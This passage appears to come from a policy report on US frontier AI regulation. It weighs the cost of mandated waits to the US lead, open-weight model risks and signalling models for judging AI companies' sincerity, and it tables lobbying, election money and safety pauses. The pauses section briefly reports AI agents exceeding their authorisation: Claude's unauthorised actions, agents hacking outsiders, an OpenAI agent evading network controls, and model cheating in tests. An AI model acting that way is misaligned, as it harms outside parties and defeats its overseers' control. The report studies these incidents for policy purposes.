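| The leader stops completely and followers don't depend on it | 90 days | 74% | 42% |
| The leader works at half speed and followers don't depend on it | 45 days | 37% | 21% |
| The leader works at half speed and followers owe half their progress to it | 23 days | 18% | 11% |

The first row is too pessimistic, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Which of the other two rows is right depends on how much followers copy the leaders. Followers read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and train on their models' answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in stricter controls on China, but if its figures are roughly right, the followers value the leader's output enough to steal it on a large scale.

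Copying also takes time, so if the leader slowed down, a follower with a stock of last year's answers could keep advancing for a while before feeling the effect.

The calculation covers a single wait. If every new model triggered a 45-day wait and the leaders never made up the lost time, a seven-month lead would run out during the fifth wait. That would be a serious loss, and it is the best argument for letting an agency shorten the wait when a foreign rival is close. A single wait in the second or third row would reduce the lead by much less than the objection implies, and the United States would still be ahead.

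Rep. Houchin answers that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites" and that the country needs both to stay ahead, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. This is easiest to defend for security rules, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model weights. The FRONTIER Act would require a safety framework to explain how the developer protects them.

### Whether developers would leave

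In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the state's present law, would push engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor later vetoed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic are both still in San Francisco almost a year after the present law took effect, but that law requires little, so their staying is weak evidence about how they would respond to a strict one.

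A developer that moved to Texas would still have to follow California's rules on models it offers to Californians, and it would still be subject to federal law. To escape the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to move abroad and give up its American customers. It would need a new supply of chips and electricity, and many of its staff would refuse to go. A large developer would be very unlikely to do this to avoid an audit that costs a few million dollars. A long ban on training more capable models might persuade it to leave, particularly if a rich country with spare electricity offered to take the company in.

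### Chips, markets and agreements

The United States' one power over models trained abroad is to restrict exports of the chips that developers need. It has not used this power consistently. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

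At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, training a model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours. All 880,000 chips running at that speed in one cluster would train it in a little over three days. Nobody could have done this, because the approvals were spread across many buyers and some of the chips may be slower. Even so, a delivery on that scale would probably have helped Chinese developers more than a 45-day delay to one American model.

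Congress may now tighten the controls, and Crowell & Moring expects that it may act before the new members arrive in January. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and an updated bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. These controls work slowly because they don't remove chips that China already has, and they give Chinese companies a reason to make their own.

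Governments can also influence foreign developers through access to the American and European markets. They can make a company that wants to sell there accept the same tests as its local rivals, which also protects those rivals from unfair competition. This has less effect on a Chinese developer with enough customers at home.

Only an agreement between governments could bind a developer that doesn't need foreign customers. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit any model. The British prime minister's proposed global pact on human control is more ambitious but at an earlier stage.

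An agreement on equal waits would largely remove the disadvantage shown in the table, because both sides would slow down, but each would worry that the other was cheating. If the second row is right, a country that secretly skipped one wait would gain about 45 days. The other country could tolerate that risk if it were seven months ahead, but the risk would be much bigger if the two were level. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were building a new model or serving customers.

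### Models that anyone can download

A halt order works on a closed model because the developer can switch off its servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the Secretary of Commerce could still make the developer take down its download page and stop work on new versions. But the order would not affect copies people had already downloaded, and officials wouldn't know who most of those people were.

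A government can therefore act usefully only before the weights are published. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, so a company that had sold access to a model for a year would need to publish a new report, with a risk assessment, to let people download it. But the company may publish the report at the same time as the weights, which is too late for anyone to object. Requiring the company to send the report to the government 30 days earlier would give officials time to issue an order.

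The test should also measure what the model can do after a determined attacker has altered it, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI tried this on its gpt-oss models before it released them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. An outside tester could repeat the exercise and would have less reason than OpenAI to stop early.

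Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with text about biological threats for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), and the filtering did not harm their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The models were small, so the method may work less well on a frontier model that can work out what it was never taught.

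American law can't make a foreign developer do any of this, but tests of American closed models can give some warning of what foreign open models will soon be able to do. If evaluators found in January that a closed model could help an amateur make a pathogen, Epoch's estimate suggests that an open model might do the same by about May. Governments would have roughly four months to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders. After a similar finding about hacking, software companies would have about as long to fix flaws in their products.

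## How to tell whether support for a binding rule is sincere

Frontier AI companies have been asking for some of these rules. Vice President JD Vance found this odd and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that distrust of the companies hinders quick oversight, even though most people agree that the industry needs it.

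Legislators have reason to care about a developer's motives, because its warning may be an attempt to gain an advantage over rivals. If the warning is sincere, it is evidence of danger, since developers know more than anyone else about what their unreleased models can do.

### Why words alone reveal little

Economists first worked on this problem in the job market. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education each has. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, in money and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't bother to study if

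1 > 2 − y*

and the more productive ones will study if

2 − y*/2 > 1

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, for example, a less productive worker would be left with 0.5 after studying and a more productive worker with 1.25, while either would have 1 without studying. The employer can then use education to tell the two kinds of worker apart, even if the workers learn nothing useful from it.

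Education works as a signal because it is harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing, however hard it was. A credible signal of a company's intentions is therefore something that a company without those intentions would lose too much by doing. Praising regulation is not such a signal, because any company can do it and lose little.

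The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for tools to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed that call, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This committed neither company to a bill or a date, so a company that hoped never to slow down could endorse it as easily as one that wanted to start slowing down the next month.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

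Governments have a similar problem when they want a rival to believe a threat or a promise. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can solve it. They can sink costs by paying up front for something like mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will hurt them at home if they break it. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He left open why leaders seem to bluff in some real cases.

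Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more kinds by separating when the sender takes a loss from whether the loss depends on what the sender does later. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in a 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The examples in the table follow their report, except for the deposit, which is an added illustration.

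| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Whether keeping the promise changes the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building facilities to test models |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | Publicly committing to test its models |
| Instalment | Later | No | Paying for continuing verification |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the money by keeping the promise | Handing over a deposit that it gets back after complying |

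In Quek's experiments, most of these signals were more believable than a statement that cost nothing only when their cost was high. The exception was reducible costs, which helped even when they were low. The experiments measured what people believed, which may differ from what was true, but they suggest that small gestures won't earn a company much trust.

Spending is also weaker evidence of sincerity if the company gets something back for it. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilising troops also makes a country more likely to win a war, and shows that this makes bluffing possible. Security similarly benefits an AI developer by protecting its model weights from theft and reassuring business customers, so a company with no interest in public safety would still spend a lot on it.

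A signal that was honest when the company sent it may later become unreliable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could reassure rival states, gives two reasons that can also apply to companies. The gains from breaking a promise can grow until they far exceed the losses, and the people in charge, or their aims, can change. A penalty of $100 million might keep a developer with revenue of $500 million from breaking its promise, but probably not one with revenue of $50 billion.

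*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the further concern that a signal's meaning changes as people respond to incentives. Publishing a safety framework used to set a developer apart. California now requires large developers to publish one, so doing so reveals almost nothing about their intentions, though the framework's contents still might.

### A simple model of the company's choice

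Suppose a company is deciding whether to back a bill or stay silent. It will back the bill if

R + p(V + G − C) > 0

where

- R is the credit it earns for speaking, whether or not the bill passes;
- p is how much its support raises the chance of passage;
- V is the value it puts on the safety gained;
- G is its private gain, for example from burdens on rivals or the end of state laws it dislikes;
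- C is what the rule would cost it, including lost sales.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each have an R of 5 and a C of 100. The company committed to safety has a V of 120, and the uncommitted one has a V of 10.

| Situation | Committed company | Uncommitted company | Who backs the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02, G = 20 | 5 + 0.02 × 40 = 5.8 | 5 − 0.02 × 70 = 3.6 | Both |
| p = 0.3, G = 20 | 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17 | 5 − 0.3 × 70 = −16 | Only the committed company |
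| p = 0.3, G = 110 | 5 + 0.3 × 130 = 44 | 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 | Both |

When the chance that its support decides the outcome, p, is 0.02, the uncommitted company gains 5 from speaking and expects to lose only 1.4 from the law. It keeps supporting the bill until p reaches about 0.07. Support is therefore the strongest evidence of sincerity when a bill is close to passing and the company's position could decide the outcome. The president opposes binding rules and can veto them, so for now one more endorsement probably changes the odds very little.

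The same hostility can make support more informative in another way, because R may be negative. A developer that asks Congress for rules the administration dislikes risks damaging its relationship with the Commerce Department, which showed in June how quickly it can take a model off the market. If R were −5 and G were 20, the uncommitted company would stay silent at both values of p, and the committed one would speak only when p is 0.3.

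If the private gain G is large enough, the uncommitted company also supports the rule, and support again fails to distinguish the two companies. At a p of 0.3, this happens when G is above about 73. The gain need not come from burdening start-ups. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that a new model loses its commercial value as soon as a competitor releases a better one. If all the leading developers slowed down together, each model would have longer to earn back its cost.

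In the model, a company can oppose a bill without being indifferent to safety, because V depends on what the company expects that particular rule to achieve. If the committed company thought the bill was useless, its V would fall to zero. With a G of 20 and a p of 0.3, its total would then be −19, so, like the uncommitted company, it would not back the bill.

### How much one act should change an observer's mind

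Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let a be the share of committed companies that would perform some act, b the share of uncommitted companies that would, and q the observer's confidence beforehand that the company is committed. After seeing the act, the observer's confidence should be

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be committed as not, so q is 0.5. If 80 per cent of committed companies and 70 per cent of uncommitted ones would endorse a general call for regulation, an endorsement raises the observer's confidence that the company is committed to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 per cent. Suppose 80 per cent of committed companies would also perform another act, but only 10 per cent of uncommitted ones would, because it is too burdensome for them. Performing that act raises the observer's confidence from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or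 about 89 per cent.

Repeating an easy act doesn't add much evidence of sincerity. Five endorsements of the weaker kind would raise confidence to about 66 per cent if each were independent evidence, but they usually aren't, because the same executives and communications office produce all of them.

A company's failure to act can also be evidence about its sincerity. Under the same assumptions, 20 per cent of committed companies and 90 per cent of uncommitted ones would not perform the act that requires a sacrifice. An observer who sees a company pass up a clear chance to perform it should lower their confidence that the company is committed from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. If the company instead declined to give the easy endorsement, that confidence would fall only to 40 per cent.

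Nobody can measure these percentages, and people who distrust the industry will choose different ones. Someone who thinks 40 per cent of uncommitted companies would perform the costly act should put the chance that the company is committed at 67 per cent instead of 89. The calculation is still useful because people can then discuss how likely an uncommitted company would be to do the same thing. Dividing companies into committed and uncommitted is also a simplification. A company employs people with different aims, and a chief executive may believe in a rule that the sales department is trying to weaken.

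### "Then slow down yourselves"

TechRadar raised the common objection to the companies' September statements that, if the companies really think development is dangerously fast, they could slow down without waiting for a law, because they control their own research schedules and release dates. None of the companies had named an upcoming model that it would delay as part of the initiative.

The objection fails when a company wants everyone to slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. In this illustration, each cell lists the company's payoff first and its rival's second.

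| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company keeps going | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever its rival does, the company does better by continuing, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops and 2 instead of 0 if the rival continues. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that binds both companies is a standard way out of it. A company with these payoffs can sincerely support such a rule while racing as hard as it can, just as fishing companies ask for catch limits while they continue to fish.

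Stopping alone may also do little for safety. If four other developers continue, dangerous models arrive only slightly later, and the developer that stopped loses influence over how they are built. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that American labs and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The Irish Times (2026) reports that in June Anthropic said the world should have the option to pause but cautioned against relying on a unilateral pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules.

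But the dilemma excuses a company only from costs that would make it lose the race, and many of the duties in the current bills wouldn't do that. A developer can hire an outside auditor, give evaluators access to its records, publish their findings and report its own incidents even if its rivals do none of these things. In the earlier example, the licensed verifier cost a very large developer $6 million a year, or 0.06 per cent of its spending. If a company asks Congress to make verification mandatory but won't pay for it voluntarily, competition is not a sufficient explanation.

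Developers can even delay releases, within limits. One that is two months ahead of its nearest rival can hold back a release for two weeks and still be first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's decision to pause some of its work in August. To her, pacing the frontier means that labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether or not anyone forces them to. How long a company can continue to do this will depend partly on market pressure.

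Companies can also make their restraint conditional on that of their rivals. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer pause certain work whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers hear about the result and pause related work too. A company that wants a general slowdown but fears slowing down alone should find such an offer attractive. An uncommitted company might make the same offer if it was sure its rivals would refuse, so the offer is stronger evidence of sincerity when they seem likely to accept. However, competitors who agree on the pace of their work may break antitrust law. Il Foglio reports that Amodei has asked for government mediation or an exemption for this reason.

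### Questions about the rule a company supports

**Does the company back a specific text?** The phrase "sensible regulation" can refer to almost any rule. A company that endorses section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has accepted that the Secretary of Commerce could halt its models, and reporters can later check whether its lobbyists tried to weaken the section. But a company risks little by endorsing a bill it expects to fail, or one it wrote itself with duties it chose. A company that refuses to endorse a bill may still sincerely support binding rules, because some bills are badly drafted.

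**Does that text bind the company itself?** Il Foglio uses this distinction to separate the parts of Amodei's September plan. Placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic binds Anthropic, whereas common limits on progress would also bind its competitors. The answer often depends on the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a licensed verifier starts at $10 billion in AI spending over the past three years, so a developer that had spent $9 billion could endorse the duty without having to meet it. A law can also place almost no burden on a company it covers if the company already does everything the law would require.

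**What would the company lose and gain?** Outsiders can rarely put a figure on either, but they can watch how the company responds when a bill changes. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave strict state laws in force and keep most of the federal duties. For a developer that dislikes those state laws, the revision removes much of the private gain. A company that supported the July text and went quiet in November probably wanted relief from the state laws, unless it had some other objection to the revision.

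Il Foglio warns that a regulator's approval could become a developer's best defence in court, which would let the company keep the profits while the public bore the remaining risk. It recommends that companies that comply with the rules should still be open to liability. A company that accepted both the audits and the liability would be giving up valuable protection from lawsuits.

A company that would benefit from a rule may still support it sincerely. According to Olson, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere in September, even though his proposals would be good for his business in the long term. But an uncommitted company might have said the same thing for the benefit alone, so observers have to look for other evidence.

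### Questions about what the company does

**What does the company ask for in private, and what does it fund?** A quiet request to delete a clause can affect a bill more than a public essay, so a company's influence is often greatest where the public can't see it. American lobbyists have to report which issues they worked on and how much they spent, but not which side they took. Proposed amendments, letters from trade associations and political donations can help show a company's position, but they can also mislead. A company may ask for an amendment that fixes a real mistake, belong to a trade association that opposes a bill the company likes, or donate to a candidate because of an unrelated issue such as energy.

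**Does the company already act as the rule would require?** This test applies to burdens a company can take on alone. The details matter more than the announcement, especially who chooses the outside evaluators, what they may publish and whether the company can dismiss them. Olson notes that critics already object to METR evaluating Anthropic because of financial and personal ties between them. Early compliance can also be strategic, because if regulators copy the practices of the first company to adopt them, only its rivals will have to rebuild their systems.

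**Did the company keep earlier promises when doing so hurt its business?** Spence treated signalling costs as a substitute for reputation, because most job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. Frontier developers are few and deal with the same officials year after year, so their records should be informative. Because a promise to test models is easy to keep while the tests find nothing, the relevant evidence is how a company behaved once a promise stood in the way of a release, a contract or a funding round.

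A company's record of keeping its commitments can be hard to judge. In a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei claimed that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company's leaders of breaking or quietly weakening important ones. People can disagree about this partly because many promises are so vague that they are almost impossible to break. Simply counting broken promises would also favour companies that never made any promises.

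A company may have a good reason to change a promise, for example if new research shows that a test it committed to is useless. Timing helps distinguish such changes from those made for convenience. A company gives little reason for suspicion if it announces the change a year before the promise would have constrained it and explains what will replace it. A change in the week before a launch is much harder to defend.

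### Why sincerity does not settle whether the rule is good

A company can support a good law for selfish reasons. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals known as CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on them. It was developing substitutes it could expect to sell, and scholars still disagree about how far profit explains its change of position. The treaty that governments agreed the next year still led to the near-elimination of CFCs, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

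A company that sincerely fears a catastrophe might still support a bad rule, such as a licensing system so slow that it delays useful medical research and leaves the dangerous models to a developer abroad. A legislator judging a bill should add up its effects on everyone, including the company's rivals and customers. The company's own gain, G, matters in that sum only if it harms someone else, for example through higher prices or fewer competitors. TechRadar similarly argues that Vance's suspicion of the companies doesn't settle whether regulation is necessary.

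Motives matter more when the public has to rely on a company's claims or promises. If a developer testifies that an audit would take nine months, few outsiders can check the estimate, so a committee will want to know whether the company benefits from a longer deadline. A sound statute reduces this reliance by giving officials their own evidence and a way to enforce the company's duties.

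## What the companies' records show

All of the six leading American developers except Microsoft signed the White House accord in September. The six disagree much more about binding law. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and concluded that their most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development.

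The table adds xAI and what the companies have done. "Self-reported" means the claim relies on what the company or group says about itself. "Unknown" means none of the works named in this section settles the point.

| Company | Position on binding rules | Federal lobbying | Money in the 2026 elections | Pauses and delays in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June framework and October draft bill: outside evaluation and a power to block models | $2.1 million, July–September 2026 | Part-funds Public First, which spent over $63 million (self-reported) | Three (self-reported) |
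| OpenAI | September call for mandatory national rules; backs the FRONTIER Act's audits but not the whole bill | $1.5 million, July–September 2026 | Company: unknown. Its president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future | Three (self-reported) |
| Google | As of November 2026: self-certification and yearly audits | Usually over $3 million a quarter | Unknown | None known |
| Meta | As of November 2026: no review before release | $5.1 million, July–September 2023; 2026 unknown | Two company-backed groups, launched in 2025 | One (self-reported) |
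| Microsoft | 2023 blueprint: licences for models and data centres | At least $2 million a quarter since 2021 | Unknown | None known |
| xAI | No detailed proposal known | Unknown | Musk spent over $445 million of his own, on many causes | None known |

### What changed after SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and eventually hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that would let the state enforce the law only after harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

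In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic asks for an agency that could block a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, the kind of early enforcement the company resisted two years earlier.

OpenAI argued in 2024 that such rules should come from the federal government, so its request for federal rules in September was less of a change than it looked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before release. But OpenAI's tone has changed since March 2025, when it offered the government cooperation in return for lighter regulation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). It now also wants every state AI safety law to require independent audits.

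CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's outside audits without endorsing the whole bill. Its lobbyists have backed some of the bill's regulatory provisions, according to a Washington Examiner report relayed by amuse on X. Supporting audits costs a company of OpenAI's size very little, while a government power to halt its models could cost it billions. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI's policy agenda doesn't address whether the government's testing centre should have that power.

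Google proposes a new body funded by industry and supervised by government. A developer would certify its own model to this body before releasing anything significantly more capable. Established audit firms would check the company every year, at first mainly to see whether it had followed its own process. Google would therefore accept a compliance audit but not a general government power to block a release.

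Meta still rejects review before release. Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month." He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues, but his plan includes no outside audit.

As written, Microsoft's 2023 blueprint is stricter than anything Google or OpenAI now proposes, because a regulator would license both powerful models and the data centres that train them. But it is more than three years old, and a company gives up nothing by leaving an old proposal on its website. Licensing data centres might also benefit Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud companies, because smaller rivals would find the licences harder to get. When Mustafa Suleyman recently said there is no way forward without regulation, he didn't say whether Microsoft still wants licences.

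Musk endorsed the direction of Amodei's September essay on social media, even though a slowdown could cost him money. Anthropic has agreed to pay his company up to $120.5 billion for computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But his endorsement does not commit xAI to anything.

### What Anthropic asked for in public and in private

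Anthropic's June framework gave the most detail of the five on how to keep assessors independent, and its ideas included assigning them at random. The October draft bill was weaker. It would let labs pay their evaluators and leave decisions about halts to a judge, and published accounts of it don't mention random assignment.

The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock, who called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, also said it was "more than other frontier labs have done", CNA reports. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework.

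In his November essay, Amodei asked for still more. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. These concessions are valuable because companies would give up two private gains from a federal bill: relief from state laws and a legal defence.

A reasonable explanation for the weaker October text is that Anthropic was trying to win votes in a Republican Congress, whereas the Democrats had won the midterms by the time Amodei published his essay. The draft became public only when Politico reported it, so a less flattering explanation is that the company asks for less when it thinks the public isn't listening. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing a new draft that includes both concessions.

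### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying between July and September, and OpenAI spent $1.53 million. Both amounts were record highs for the companies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and they are comparable because the companies used the same accounting method. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* gives Google's and Microsoft's usual lobbying spending. The Meta figure in the table comes from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

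These sums are too small to be costly signals. Anthropic's revenue in the same three months was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it spent about 17 minutes of revenue on lobbying. The subjects the companies lobbied on are not much more informative. OpenAI sought antitrust protection so that competitors could share information, which would help companies coordinate a slowdown for safety or form a cartel. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were trying to deter regulation as much as to win government support for their industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The filings can neither confirm nor refute her view.

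Election spending is more revealing because candidates' positions are public. In the United States, groups called super PACs can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if they act independently of the campaigns. Leading the Future, the largest such network in AI, wants light federal rules and opposes separate state ones. Its biggest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

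Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei help fund, supports candidates who want stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. The spending totals are higher than CNBC's count of federal filings up to 20 October, which put the two sides at about $39 million and $34 million.

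The two sides fought hardest over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. A Leading the Future affiliate spent $8.3 million against him, and a group backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary by 39 per cent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complains that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation. The midterm figures show that this is false. They are also evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory, because a company that only wanted one convenient federal rule would have little reason to spend millions electing a candidate who wrote a strict state law. Anthropic's October draft, which would have overridden some state laws, weakens this point.

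In September Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules that same month, so he may have changed his mind. He may also have seen that the money was doing more harm than good. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from voters of both parties.

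According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), Meta set up two super PACs of its own in 2025 and promised one of them "tens of millions" of dollars to support AI-friendly state candidates. This spending matches Meta's stated opposition to new restrictions. Musk's $445 million went to so many causes that it isn't evidence of his view of AI rules.

### Whether the companies chose their pauses

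A pause is better evidence of commitment when no incident forced it and the company lost something by it.

| When | Company | What stopped | Stated reason | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Cybersecurity risks | Chosen |
| Summer 2026, several weeks | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Claude's unauthorised actions in tests | Forced by incidents |
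| August 2026, two weeks | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face breach | Forced by an incident |
| Announced by 25 September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent evaded network controls | Forced by an incident |
| Reported in September 2026 | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Largely chosen |
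| November 2026–January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of safety | Chosen, with possible commercial benefits |

The summer pauses are weak evidence of the companies' motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second leading lab to disclose a pause, after OpenAI. A company whose agents have just attacked outsiders faces lawsuits, angry customers and official investigations, so almost any management would stop to find out what went wrong. The Federal Trade Commission has since demanded information from both companies about their safety incidents.

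Anthropic did more than the minimum. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports, based on the company's own blog, that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to attribute to pressure. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI gave up a planned launch only days after Anthropic had released a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5. But businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI would also have had a commercial reason to wait. The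 loss was also temporary, since OpenAI soon had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Outsiders can't check that estimate, but no incident forced the decision, and a model earns much less money while customers can't buy it.

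Meta's delay is the hardest to interpret. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A company can therefore cite its own restraint to argue either for or against a law.

### The six-week delay

Amodei says Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). He said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if the company wasn't satisfied by January, according to the AP report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. He called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay could use up almost half of it.

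The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which it told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect the model from theft. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the delay, accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But only Anthropic knows the original start date, and it will decide for itself when the protection is good enough.

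The delay may also have suited Anthropic. The weights are its most valuable asset, so protecting them from theft serves its own interests. The new start date comes after December, when the company expects to have all the computing capacity it is renting from Musk's company. Nothing shows that this was the reason for the delay, but an outsider can't rule out that Anthropic would have waited anyway. It also kept releasing new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November.

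Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect it to cost the company much. MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares.

On the other side, Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. If Anthropic's original schedule was what it says it was, the company is risking a real loss of sales by slowing down while a competitor keeps releasing models.

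### Promises kept, missed and withdrawn

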